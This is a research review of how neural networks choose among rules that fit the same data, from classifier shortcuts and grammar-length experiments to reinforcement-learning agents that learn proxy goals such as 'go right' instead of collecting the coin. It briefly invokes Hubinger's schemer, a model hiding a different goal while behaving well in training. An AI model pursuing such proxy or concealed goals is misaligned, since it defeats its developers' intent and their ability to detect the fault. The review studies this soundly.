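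In an invented case, two features both match the label in every training example, but the first has a signal three times as strong. The model's score is a weighted sum of the two signals, and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent increases the first weight three times as fast, and that weight multiplies a signal three times as strong, so the first feature contributes nine times as much to the score throughout training. When the score reaches 5, 4.5 of it comes from the first feature and 0.5 from the second. A model trained on the second feature alone would also reach 5, but later. If a test example then has the two features favoring different labels, the model follows the first, by 4.5 to 0.5. Adding more training examples of the same kind does not change the nine-to-one ratio.

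By Pezeshki and colleagues' definition, feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the network's response to feature 2 at the end of training, even though feature 2 has not changed. They prove that this happens when the two features have different strengths and the network's learning of one affects its learning of the other. The proof covers very wide networks that sort inputs into two classes and whose outputs change almost linearly with their parameters.

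They also show the effect in a small network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. After the researchers moved the points slightly to open a narrow gap between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer, switching optimizers and adding standard forms of regularization did not restore the curved boundary.

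In one thought experiment, a network studies a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. It can fit the book perfectly by learning chess or by learning the simpler rule of following the arrows. Once it follows the arrows, it makes no errors on the book, so training no longer pushes it to learn chess.

If confidence is what stops the learning, limiting confidence should help. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores, so that examples keep affecting the weights after the network gets them right. They tested this on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell low digits from high ones and the digits' colors also predict the label. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network that identified every digit correctly would score only 75 percent. In the test images, the relation between color and label was mostly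 reversed. A network trained with the usual penalty scored 23.7 percent on them, and one trained with the new penalty scored 68.4 percent. Both networks still followed the color when shown colored images without digits, but the second was less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh the color when both were present.

This is good evidence that a network can learn the second feature and that ordinary training stops before it does. It is weaker evidence about ambiguous data, because color matched the training labels more often than the digit did. The researchers also acknowledge that they used the test images to help choose the strength of the penalty.

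By this account, the network learns the rule with the strongest signal, a property close to salience. A short description helps a rule only if it also makes the rule quick to learn. This fits experiments by Hermann and colleagues in which enlarging an object made a network rely on its color. It also fits Hermann and Lampinen's failure to decode the hard "exclusive or" feature from networks that used an easier feature.

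The speed and volume accounts predict different outcomes for a network that has already mastered the complex rule before it meets ambiguous data. If speed alone matters, the network should keep that rule, because the new examples barely change it. If volume matters, random disturbances during further training should gradually move it toward the simpler rule. The retraining experiments by Scimeca and colleagues and by Park and colleagues somewhat support the volume account. But neither is a clean test, because Scimeca and colleagues began by disturbing the parameters at random, and Park and colleagues used networks that recognized the objects poorly.

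### Compression: when a complex rule pays for itself

Neither of these accounts gives a simple formula for how much data would reverse a preference. Marty and colleagues derive one by treating training as compression. As with prequential code length, a sender transmits the labels to a receiver who has the inputs, but here the sender first describes a model and then sends whatever corrections its predictions require. For a model p and N examples, the average length of the message is

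total bits = L(p) + N × c(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and c(p) is the average number needed per label once the receiver has it. The theory is that training finds the model with the shortest total message.

Let rule 1 be the simpler one, with the lower description cost L₁, and let rule 2 predict the labels better, with the lower cost per example c₂. The totals are equal when L₁ + Nc₁ = L₂ + Nc₂, which gives the switching point

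N* = (L₂ − L₁) / (c₁ − c₂).

If the complex rule takes 300 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bit on each example, N* is 300/0.1 = 3,000 examples. With 1,000 examples it saves only 100 bits, so the simple rule still gives the shorter message. With 10,000 examples it saves 1,000 bits, so its message is 700 bits shorter than the simple rule's.

As the two rules come closer to fitting the data equally well, the complex rule saves fewer bits per example, so it needs more examples to make up for its extra 300 bits. A saving of 0.01 bit per example puts the switching point at 30,000 examples, and a saving of 0.001 bit puts it at 300,000. On an ambiguous training set the saving is zero, so the simple rule's message stays 300 bits shorter and more data of the same kind never reverses the choice. Hubinger's schemer would be an example, because it behaves in training just as a model with the intended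 goal would.

It takes surprisingly few separating examples to change this. Suppose the complex rule is always right and the simple rule is wrong in a fraction ε of cases. If the simple rule makes its predictions with the appropriate confidence, its cost per example is

c₁ = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

The table shows the results for a difference of 300 bits in description length.

| Share of separating examples | Bits saved per example | Examples needed to switch | Separating examples among them |
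|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.469 | 640 | 64 |
| 1 percent | 0.081 | 3,700 | 37 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.0114 | 26,000 | 26 |
| 0.01 percent | 0.00147 | 204,000 | 20 |
| None | 0 | never | none |

As examples that separate the two rules become rarer, the total amount of data needed to favor the complex rule grows without limit, but the number of separating examples needed falls, because a rare error takes more bits to encode than a common one. If the theory is right, a developer who wants the complex rule should look for a few dozen cases in which the rules disagree rather than collect another hundred thousand in which they agree. Reinforcement-learning agents seem to respond in a similar way to rare levels that separate the rules.

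The volume account leads to the same formula if volume falls as 2⁻ᴷ. A network that makes no training errors can keep the simple rule only by memorizing the exceptions, which adds about c₁ bits to its function's complexity for each training example. The simple rule with its exceptions therefore becomes less likely than the complex rule at the same N*. On ambiguous data, a strict compressor always picks the shorter message, but the volume account allows some networks to learn the longer rule, so only the volume account can explain a 70 to 30 split.

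### A test with digits, colors and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested whether real networks switch rules where the formula predicts. Like Pezeshki and colleagues, they trained networks to tell whether a colored handwritten digit is below 5. They could reverse a chosen share of the labels, which makes the digit a less reliable guide to the label.

Each image belongs to one of two groups, called environments. In the first, low digits are green and high digits are red, and in the second the colors are swapped. If both environments are equally common, color gives no information about the label. If three quarters of the images come from one environment, predicting the label from color is right 75 percent of the time.

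The last column of pixels holds a watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels. Each environment has its own set of K random patterns. The watermark shows which environment an image comes from, and therefore how to read its color, so a network that uses both the watermark and the color can predict every label, including the reversed ones. To do this, it must memorize 2K patterns, so increasing K makes the watermark rule more complex.

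They measured each rule's description length as the prequential code length of networks trained on that rule's feature alone. They then measured the bits needed per label as the same networks' loss on fresh images from the original mixture. They also included partly trained networks as candidates. A network that has learned only the rough shapes of digits has a shorter description length than one that reads them well, but it needs more bits per label. For each amount of data, they predicted that training would choose the candidate with the lowest total of description length and bits for all the labels.

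They then trained new networks on the full images, with different amounts of data. To find which feature each network used, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. The observed switching point was the amount of data at which shuffling the second feature began to lower accuracy more than shuffling the first.

In their Scenario A, color was right 75 percent of the time, the digit was always right, and the watermark was absent. The networks followed color when they had little data and switched to the digit when they had more. This is the familiar case in which a larger training set stops networks from relying on a shortcut. Encoding each label takes about 0.81 bits with the color rule and none with a perfect digit reader, so by the formula each extra 1,000 bits in the digit rule's description would delay the switch by about 1,230 examples.

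In Scenario B, more data had the opposite effect. Color alone did not help predict the label, the digit gave the correct label 85 percent of the time, and each environment had 50 watermarks. The networks relied on the digit when they had a moderate amount of data, then moved to the watermark when they had a lot. The watermark rule predicts the training labels better, but it fails in any new setting with different watermarks. If the digit rule is the intended one, simplicity bias kept the networks on it until there was enough data for the watermark rule's better fit to outweigh its complexity.

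Marty and colleagues repeated the comparison while varying the reliability of the features and the number of watermarks. Making the currently favored feature less reliable made the switch happen earlier, as the formula predicts. Adding watermarks should delay the switch to the watermark rule, because it makes that rule longer to describe. Across all the configurations, predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The predicted values were also close to the observed ones, which the correlation alone doesn't show, since it would be just as high if every prediction were wrong by the same factor.

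The networks switched between features more gradually than the theory predicts. The theory predicts an abrupt switch because each candidate model uses a different feature, but real networks near the switching point used some of both. All the networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because estimating the code length takes a lot of computation.

A more serious limit is that prequential code length is circular, because the description lengths come from the same kind of network whose choices they predict. A compression theory based on program length fails for the networks of Shah and colleagues that memorized the exceptions to a noisy rule, but one based on description lengths from the network's own learning may still hold. A stronger test would measure description length in a different way, such as by program length or with another architecture, and check whether the switching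 points still match.

### How far the preference depends on the architecture

All three accounts take the network's design as given. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied how the preference changes with the design. They drew random parameters for many architectures and measured how rapidly the resulting functions vary across the inputs, the order of the polynomials needed to describe them, and how well their outputs compress. Simple networks with ReLU units almost always produced simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh or sine units, greater depth or larger weights made the functions much more complex.

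Residual connections, which let a signal skip a layer, lowered the complexity of the functions that networks produced. Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's signals to a standard size, stopped larger weights from raising it. Multiplying signals together, as attention layers do, increased complexity. Network width made no difference, so a wider network can represent more functions without becoming more likely to produce complex ones.

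Some networks have no preference for simpler functions. Teney and colleagues built one whose parameters set the strength of each frequency in its output, and with random parameters its functions looked like white noise. It could be trained like any other network but had no practical use. Pointing proved that quantum networks able to express every Boolean function have no bias if they receive the input bits in the most direct encoding. Carlsmith worried that the link between probability and simplicity might be true by definition. These counterexamples ease that worry because they show that a network can lack a preference for functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity.

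One experiment in *Neural Redshift* comes close to the ideal test. The images showed a handwritten digit beside a colored band, and the network had to output a number between 0 and 1 proportional to both the digit and the color's intensity, so either feature was enough. The researchers varied the activation function and multiplied each unit's input by a constant, which changes how complex the network's functions are before training. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units and a small constant, the networks relied on the color. With a medium constant they learned the digit better, and with a large one their accuracy on the digit fell again.

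The training data were the same throughout, so the change in the network must explain why it learned a different rule. It learned the digit best when its preferred complexity was neither too low nor too high. Networks therefore seem to prefer rules of a certain complexity, which is low in most popular designs, rather than always preferring the simplest rule. The experiment does not show whether volume or speed explains this preference, because the same constant could also affect which feature a network learns first.

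A low setting can also prevent a network from finding the right rule when that rule is complex. Teney and colleagues trained networks to add several whole numbers and decide whether the remainder after division fell below a threshold. ReLU networks solved the version in which the answer changes slowly as the sum grows. When the answer changes more often, they fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions solved every version after the researchers tuned the constant.

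Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, combine parts that raise complexity with parts that lower it. To see which tendency is stronger, Teney and colleagues generated text from 1,000 untrained copies of the 2019 language model GPT-2, each with random weights. They gave each copy one random token and had it generate 100 more. The standard design produced fairly repetitive, compressible sequences. Replacing its activation function with ReLU made the sequences simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex.

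## What do sequence models do when two grammars or programs fit the examples?

With sequences of symbols, an experimenter can write each competing rule in full, as a grammar or a short program, and measure its length. This is rarely possible with images, because much of a rule's complexity lies in the detectors it needs. In a sequence task, the network receives symbols from a short list, so most of the complexity lies in the rule itself.

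Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. The intended rule accepts strings of zeros followed by the same number of ones. The training set contains every string of up to four digits. The rule accepts only two of these, 01 and 0011, so a rule that lists those two strings also fits all the data. The list can be shorter than a program that compares the number of zeros and ones, in which case a learner that always picks the shortest fitting rule would reject 000111. Longer training strings would lengthen the list but not the program, so the program would eventually be shorter.

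### Counting and multiplying from a single example

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, tested networks that read one sequence and write another, often after training on a single example. They compared LSTMs, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward; convolutional networks, which look at short windows of neighboring symbols; and transformers, which can relate any symbol to any other. In one task, the only training example paired an input of 40 a's with an output of 40 b's. A network could learn to write one b for each a, or to write 40 b's whatever the input. Testing it on inputs of 30 to 50 a's distinguishes the two rules.

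They trained each architecture 100 times with different seeds. The table gives the share of runs that followed a rule on every test input.

| Training data | Competing rules | LSTM with attention | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 a's become 40 b's | Count, or always write 40 | Count, 99% | Always 40, 98% | Always 40, 97% |
| 20 a's become 40 b's | Double, add 20, or always write 40 | Double, 98% | Always 40, 100% | Always 40, 100% |
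| Four strings like aaaabaaaa, which becomes b | Copy the middle symbol, or the fifth | Middle, 30% | Fifth, 100% | Middle, 69% |
| 40 single symbols, 36 of them also with "thrice" | Triple the symbol, or ignore "thrice" when the pairing is new | Neither | Triple, 75% | Ignore, 82% |

Program length explains little of this. Let m be the number of a's in the input, and suppose the programming language has that variable built in. The counting rule is then `m` and the memorizing rule is `40`, so counting is shorter, yet the transformers memorized. In the doubling task, `40` is shorter than `m*2` or `m+20`, yet the LSTMs doubled. These differences are only a character or two, and another language could reverse them. But the LSTMs' choice in that task also changed with the size of the training example, while the programs stayed almost the same length. LSTMs with attention memorized in 97 percent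 of runs when the example had 5 a's, split between all three rules when it had 10, and doubled when it had 20. Kharitonov and Chaabouni suggest that LSTMs avoid adding large numbers, which would mean their choice depends on what the architecture computes easily.

They also measured each preference by the prequential code length of the labels that each rule gives to the test examples. The network extends a rule to new cases more easily when its code length is lower. This measure reveals preferences that a count of perfect runs does not show. Only 5 percent of LSTMs without attention copied the middle symbol perfectly, but the code length for that rule averaged about 45 bits, against 89 for copying the fifth symbol.

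Kharitonov and Chaabouni conclude from these results that a network tends to follow the rule with the shorter description. This is weak evidence for a simplicity bias because the reasoning is circular. Prequential code length, their measure of description length, is computed from the network's own predictions. They note that if the sender transmits all the test examples at once, the code length is the trained network's error on those labels.

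Changing the network size reversed these preferences in only 3 of 136 settings. They depended more on dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Without dropout, LSTMs lost their preference for counting, and the share of transformers that always copied the middle symbol fell from 69 to 5 percent.

### The question-formation test

A more widely used test comes from linguistics. English speakers turn "The zebra does chuckle" into a question by moving the auxiliary verb "does" to the front. With one auxiliary there is nothing to decide, but McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, give a sentence with two:

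- Statement: "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle."
- Hierarchical rule (move the main verb's auxiliary): "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?"
- Linear rule (move the first auxiliary): "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

Every question in the training set comes from a sentence in which the first auxiliary is also the main one, so both rules fit. The training set also contains statements that the network only has to copy, and some of these do have a clause inside the subject. In the test that separates the two rules, the first word of the network's question usually shows which rule it follows.

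McCoy and colleagues trained several recurrent network designs, including LSTMs, 100 times each. The LSTMs nearly always moved the first auxiliary. A related design with one form of attention moved the main auxiliary in 78 percent of cases (the median across runs). Another design did so in 17 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the random seed.

In a second task, networks had to change past-tense sentences to the present tense. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should become "swims" to agree with "zebra", but a network that uses the nearest noun writes "swim". Every ordinary recurrent network followed the nearest noun, including those that had favored the hierarchical rule for questions. Only a network wired to match each sentence's correct grammatical structure favored the hierarchical rule in both tasks. When McCoy and colleagues removed the ambiguity from the training data, both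 an ordinary network and the specially wired one could learn either rule, so the ordinary network's behavior on ambiguous data was not due to an inability to learn the other rule.

These results seem to support a simplicity bias, since "move the first auxiliary" requires no analysis of the sentence. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) found the same strong preference in transformers. Later experiments with transformers produced different results, and the reason matters for how we measure a rule's complexity.

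*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five ways of training transformers on such tasks. Earlier studies had scored a network only on the question it wrote, whereas a language model has to predict every word of both the statement and the question. Transformers trained as language models followed the hierarchical rule on about 75 percent of the separating questions, averaged over five seeds, and some seeds reached 100 percent. None of the other four training methods gave consistently high scores across the tasks. A recurrent network also switched to the hierarchical rule when trained as a language model.

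The preference takes time to appear. Transformers fit the ambiguous data perfectly well before they apply the hierarchical rule to new sentences.

### Weighing grammars in bits

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the hierarchical rule may be the simpler one for a network that has to predict whole sentences. To test this, they wrote a grammar for each rule and used a task in which a network only has to complete a sentence with a verb that agrees with the subject.

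A grammar is a list of productions, instructions for replacing one symbol with others. In a hierarchical (context-free) grammar, a production can replace "sentence" with a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and the same noun-phrase productions then serve for subjects and objects alike. A regular grammar builds the sentence from left to right, one word at a time, and uses its symbols to keep track of what may come next. It cannot reuse a phrase in the same way, so it needs more symbols and productions as sentences become more varied. For a set of 180 sentence types, the hierarchical grammar has 25 symbols and 38 productions, and the regular one has 41 and 63. (A sentence type is a sequence of word categories, such as "determiner, singular noun, verb".)

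By Bayes' rule, the most probable grammar G given the data D is the one with the lowest total description length:

total bits = −log₂ P(G) − log₂ P(D | G).

The first term is the length of the grammar. Ahuja and colleagues give a grammar with n symbols a probability proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra symbol adds one bit. Each extra production for a symbol adds another bit, plus the bits needed to write out the production. The second term measures how well the grammar fits the data. The probability of a sentence type is the product of the probabilities of the productions that generate it, so a grammar fits badly if it spreads its probability over many sentences absent from the data.

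They also included two extreme grammars, one that lists the training sentence types and one that lets any word category follow any other. The training data were the sentence types that both the hierarchical and regular grammars generate, 120 in a varied set and 12 in a small one. The table converts their results to bits, and some totals are off by one because of rounding.

| Grammar | 120 types: grammar | 120 types: fit | 120 types: total | 12 types: grammar | 12 types: fit | 12 types: total |
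|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 529 | 922 | 1,451 | 244 | 49 | 293 |
| Regular (linear rule) | 893 | 889 | 1,782 | 274 | 43 | 317 |
| List of types | 6,589 | 828 | 7,417 | 405 | 43 | 449 |
| Any order | 84 | 3,314 | 3,398 | 74 | 175 | 248 |

On the varied set, the regular grammar fits 33 bits better than the hierarchical grammar but is 364 bits longer, so the hierarchical grammar has the lowest total. On the small set, the "any order" grammar has the lowest total, because with so little data, describing any structure takes more bits than it saves.

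Transformers trained on the varied set accordingly chose the verb that agrees with the subject in nearly 100 percent of tests where the two rules give different answers. Those trained on the small set chose it about half the time, which shows no preference for either rule. Changing the prior's penalty for extra symbols and productions did not change which grammar scored higher in the relevant comparisons.

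The match is based on only two datasets, and Ahuja and colleagues call it a correlation. It also depends on how well they wrote the grammars. When they merged redundant symbols with an automatic search, the regular grammar became much shorter, and the hierarchical grammar's advantage on the varied set fell from 330 bits to 97.

A larger problem is that the calculation counts each sentence type once, while the transformers trained on 50,000 sentences. Ahuja and colleagues took this method from earlier work on child language because they wanted to compare grammatical structures without word frequencies. Counting all 50,000 sentences changes the result. The regular grammar saves about 0.28 bits per sentence relative to the hierarchical one, so by the switching formula from the compression theory of training, it would have the lower total after about 1,300 sentences. If the types are equally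 common, the plain list of types has the lowest total at 50,000 sentences, and the hierarchical grammar still has a higher total than the regular one. A strict compressor of the training text would therefore have memorized the list, which the transformers did not do. Either they prefer short grammars more strongly than this theory implies, or something other than grammar length explains what they learned.

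The calculation also leaves out the architecture. On the small dataset, a two-layer transformer almost always followed the linear rule, while transformers with more than four layers showed no preference. The grammars and their lengths were the same for both.

### How the rest of the data and the seed change the rule

If a network learns the hierarchical rule because it helps to describe the other sentences, changing those sentences should change which rule it learns. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) tested this by keeping the ambiguous questions and varying only the statements the network had to copy. Some statements were center-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". Others were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end.

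When all the statements in the training data were right-branching, or there were none, the networks from all 50 seeds failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When all the statements were center-embedded, the networks strongly favored that rule. In a center-embedded sentence the subject can be any distance from its verb, so a model that groups words into phrases predicts better than one that relies on nearby words. This fits the description-length account, although Qin and colleagues did not calculate the length of any grammar.

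The questions were ambiguous in every condition, but the statements in the training set gave indirect evidence for one kind of grammar, and that evidence affected how the networks formed questions. An experimenter who wants to measure a network's prior over goals therefore has to check that the rest of the training data does not indirectly favor one goal.

Qin and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of statement and again trained 50 seeds on each mixture. Every network was perfect on new sentences of the familiar kind, but results on the separating tests varied widely. Some runs settled at either 0 or 100 percent hierarchical, while others kept swinging between the rules until training ended. The runs that settled are direct evidence of path dependence, since networks with the same architecture and data ended with opposite rules.

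The variety of the sentences had a separate effect. When the center-embedded statements had fewer than five different grammatical structures, the networks applied the hierarchical rule to those structures but not to new ones. With about 5 to 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the general rule. Networks trained on Ahuja and colleagues' small set may have shown no preference for a similar reason.

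Ahuja and colleagues found that one network can contain both rules. They took a transformer partway through training, when it followed the hierarchical rule in 30 percent of tests that separate the two rules, and tried switching off some of its attention heads (components that move information between words). Switching off one set left a smaller network that always followed the hierarchical rule, and switching off another left one that never did. They could find both smaller networks through most of training, even as the full network came to favor the hierarchical rule. After they added 10,000 examples that separate the rules to the training data, they could no longer find a part that followed the linear rule. When the training data fit both rules, the rule a network learns may therefore be the stronger of two competing mechanisms, and the weaker one can persist.

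*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) extends the test to natural text, using Wikipedia articles in English, German, Russian and Japanese. It compares models trained on two versions of the text of equal size, one with the sentences that support a hierarchical rule removed and one with such sentences added, so that any difference between the models comes from that evidence.

### Changing what is simple for the network

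A network can also favor a rule because its architecture makes that rule easy to express. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) gave small transformers a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. Programs that analyze grammar often use stacks to keep track of unfinished phrases. The best of these networks produced the hierarchical rule's full question 32 percent of the time, while earlier networks without grammatical information typically scored zero. In a version of the tense task, it still favored the nearest noun. DuSell and Cotterell point out that simplicity always depends on how a learner represents rules. The invariance constant reflects the same dependence, with the architecture here serving as the description language.

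They also show that the scoring method can change which rule a model appears to follow. An ordinary transformer usually began its questions with the main auxiliary, as the hierarchical rule requires, but when they scored whole questions, its output agreed more often with the linear rule.

Yang and colleagues trained two versions of a transformer to work through nested arithmetic problems step by step. At each step, one version had access to all the earlier working, and the other only to the part for the current subproblem. They prove that if the first version learns a rule shorter than any rule based on the subproblem alone, its answers must depend on irrelevant surrounding text. Both versions were almost perfect on problems like those in training. When the working was one and a half to two times longer than the training limit, the restricted version got 99.6 percent right and the unrestricted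 version got 14.2 percent. Guessing among ten digits would give 10 percent, so the lower score alone cannot show whether the unrestricted version followed a shorter rule that no longer worked or answered almost at random.

### Why a rule for text is not yet a goal

Unlike the image experiments, the grammar comparison measures a rule's length without training a network, which avoids the circularity of prequential code length, and it measures that length and the rule's fit to the data in the same unit.

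It also shows that a rule's length depends on what else the learner has to describe. Taken alone, "move the first auxiliary" is shorter than "move the main auxiliary", because the second instruction needs a way to find the main clause. A network that uses a hierarchical grammar for the rest of the text can already find the main clause, so the two instructions add about the same length to its description. This added length is the conditional complexity K(rule | grammar). Carlsmith makes the same point about goals when he argues that a capable model needs concepts such as honesty whatever its goal is. Ranking goals by their length in isolation can therefore give the wrong order.

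However, these grammars describe behavior, not an outcome that the behavior serves. The hierarchical rule is a policy that states which question to write for each statement. A system with a goal would change its behavior when its usual method failed. For example, a network that formed questions to get answers would rephrase a question that a listener had not understood. The networks in these experiments have no listener and only one acceptable output for each input, so no test could reveal such a goal.

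The difference affects what the lengths mean, because Hubinger's argument is about the length of a goal, not of a policy, in a model that also contains a procedure for pursuing that goal. Nothing in these experiments indicates that the networks contain such a procedure. Ahuja and colleagues claim only that their transformers behave as an ideal learner who preferred the hierarchical grammar would, not that they represent that grammar internally.

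## Which goals do reinforcement-learning agents adopt when several earn the same reward?

An agent in a maze can show that it has a goal by heading for the same object from many starting points and by many routes, which a network writing sentences cannot do. Five studies from 2022 to 2026 therefore address the question about goals more directly than the work on classifiers and grammars does. They are less informative about complexity, because the researchers chose goals that are easy to picture, such as a coin or a yellow line, and did not measure how long a description each goal needs.

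### Coins and corners

The CoinRun result comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Langosco, Koch and colleagues expected agents to adopt proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may be easier to learn because it uses features that are simpler or that the network happens to be biased toward, or because it gives the agent signs of success more often.

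The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of these levels made the agents run past it far less often in the tests, and raising that percentage made them do so even less often.

An agent that ignores coins will still touch some of them on its way. Langosco and colleagues measured how often this happens by making the coin invisible. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it slightly less often than this baseline, so they may have been slightly attracted to it.

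Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. Their agent scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible. When they varied the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to get coins anywhere in the level.

The proxy goal was harder to train away in a maze. Langosco and colleagues always put cheese in the upper right corner during training, and the agent later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, which they gradually enlarged. The agents still relied on location until the region was quite large, although "go to the corner" no longer fit all the training data. They may have learned a longer goal, such as going to the corner and then looking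 for cheese nearby.

Agents in these experiments often learn the easier goal, but the experiments don't establish what makes it easier. "Go right" and "go to the corner" are short goals, but they also don't require the network to recognize a coin or a piece of cheese, and an agent can make visible progress toward either with almost every move.

Different parts of one agent can follow different proxies. The training algorithm, PPO, trains an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate was highest at the end of the level, and across 950 images the presence of a coin did not significantly change it. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor moved the agent through it and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which the agent reached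 the wall.

The actor had apparently learned "go right", while the critic's estimates fit "go to the wall". The two share most of their network and learned from the same episodes, so data and architecture do not determine the goal by themselves. However, the actor chooses actions, while the critic estimates future reward. In training, reward always came soon after the agent reached the wall, so a high estimate there was correct, and the critic had no training data from beyond it.

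To avoid mistaking aimless behavior for a wrong goal, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path. The first is that the agent is heading for some square, with every square equally likely in advance. The second is that it is following a fixed table of reactions to whatever lies ahead of it. On simulated paths in a 20-by-20 grid, the first explanation had a probability above 0.999 for paths to the place where the goal used to be, and about 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered. The method needs a list of possible goals and a prior over them, which are hard to supply for anything larger than a small grid.

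### Goals that leave out a condition

In Keys and Chests, another maze game in the same study, the agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited the reward, and an agent that focused on collecting them did well. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

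"Collect keys" and "open chests" are about equally short, so length does not explain why the agent learned to collect keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent collects keys more often than it opens chests, which would make collecting keys easier to learn.

A gridworld built by Shah and colleagues comes closer to comparing goals of different lengths. The 14-by-14 grid starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains one point for each apple and loses one point when a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone. "Collect shields first" is a shorter goal that leaves out the condition that monsters remain.

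The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the two goals rarely conflict in the shortest episodes. Agents trained on 25 steps collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200, even after all the monsters were gone. Their behavior was between what the two goals would produce. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200, which shows that the network could learn the conditional goal.

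This is some evidence that agents drop a condition when it rarely matters during training. It is weak evidence that they prefer short goals, because the agents trained on short episodes also had far more practice at collecting shields than at collecting apples in safety. Shah and colleagues report averages over eight seeds, after discarding the best and worst of ten. An intermediate average could come from eight agents that each learned a mixed goal or from agents that learned different goals, and discarding the extremes hides any rare outcome.

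In a second gridworld, agents earn a point for each tree they chop, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. Early in training, agents chop so slowly that "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" both call for more chopping. As the agents improved, they cleared almost all the trees and then earned very little for a long time. Eventually they learned to stop chopping when six or fewer trees remained. They adopted the longer goal, chopping sustainably, only after the shorter one had failed. When the researchers let the regrowth rate fall to zero, the trees died out before the agents could learn the longer goal.

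Shah and colleagues also describe an unplanned failure. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit colored spheres in a hidden order, often alongside a bot that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it too and scored worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included its falling score. "Follow the bot" is a much shorter rule than "work out the order and keep to it". But the training method also rewarded the network for predicting where the bot was, which must have made the bot unusually salient.

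Most of these environments were built to produce a wrong goal, so according to Shah and colleagues, the environments reveal little about how often wrong goals arise in practice.

### An apparent preference for color

In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random position, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89 percent of the time (102 episodes), not counting cases where the line blocked the way to the gem. It seemed to have learned to go to yellow objects, much as the classifiers of Scimeca and colleagues learned to sort by color.

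Ramanauskas and Şimşek examined this result by training over 1,000 agents and testing them in more than 10 million episodes. They shrank the maze to five by five squares to cut the computing time for one training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes. They also redrew the objects in pure colors, and they removed dead ends so that an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other.

The first 100 agents, differing only in random seed, mostly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose it over the gem, while others still chose the gem. If the agents had simply learned to pursue yellow objects, the line's color should not have mattered.

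The image format explains this, because it represents yellow as a mixture of red and green. The agent receives a separate grid of numbers for each basic color, so it can find a yellow line in either the red or the green grid, and nothing in training favors one over the other. The table shows what each kind of agent can detect against a black background.

| Objects in the test | Agent that uses the red grid | Agent that uses the green grid |
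|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Both | Gem only |
| Green line and yellow gem | Gem only | Both |
| Red line and green line | Red line only | Green line only |

An agent that uses the green grid cannot detect the red line, so it should choose the yellow gem instead. It can detect both a green line and a yellow gem, and the line has the familiar shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this explanation with 100 new agents trained on black backgrounds. Given a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly between the two, and many had no strong preference, as expected if they used both grids. An agent's preference for green over red accounted for 56 percent of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line (R² = 0.56). This is good support for the explanation, but it leaves a lot unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the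 red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned the shape.

The background images may also account for much of the 89 percent figure. The textures behind the maze are not spread evenly over the three grids, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek think this is why their first agents chose the gem over the red line so consistently. With black backgrounds, the results for the red and green lines looked much more alike.

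"Find the line in the red grid" and "find the line in the green grid" are equally long descriptions. A prior that depends only on length would give them equal probability, which fits the even split, but a prior that ignores length could fit it too. The experiment does show that the seed can determine which of two equally simple goals an agent learns, and that an observer who sees only one agent can easily misdescribe its goal.

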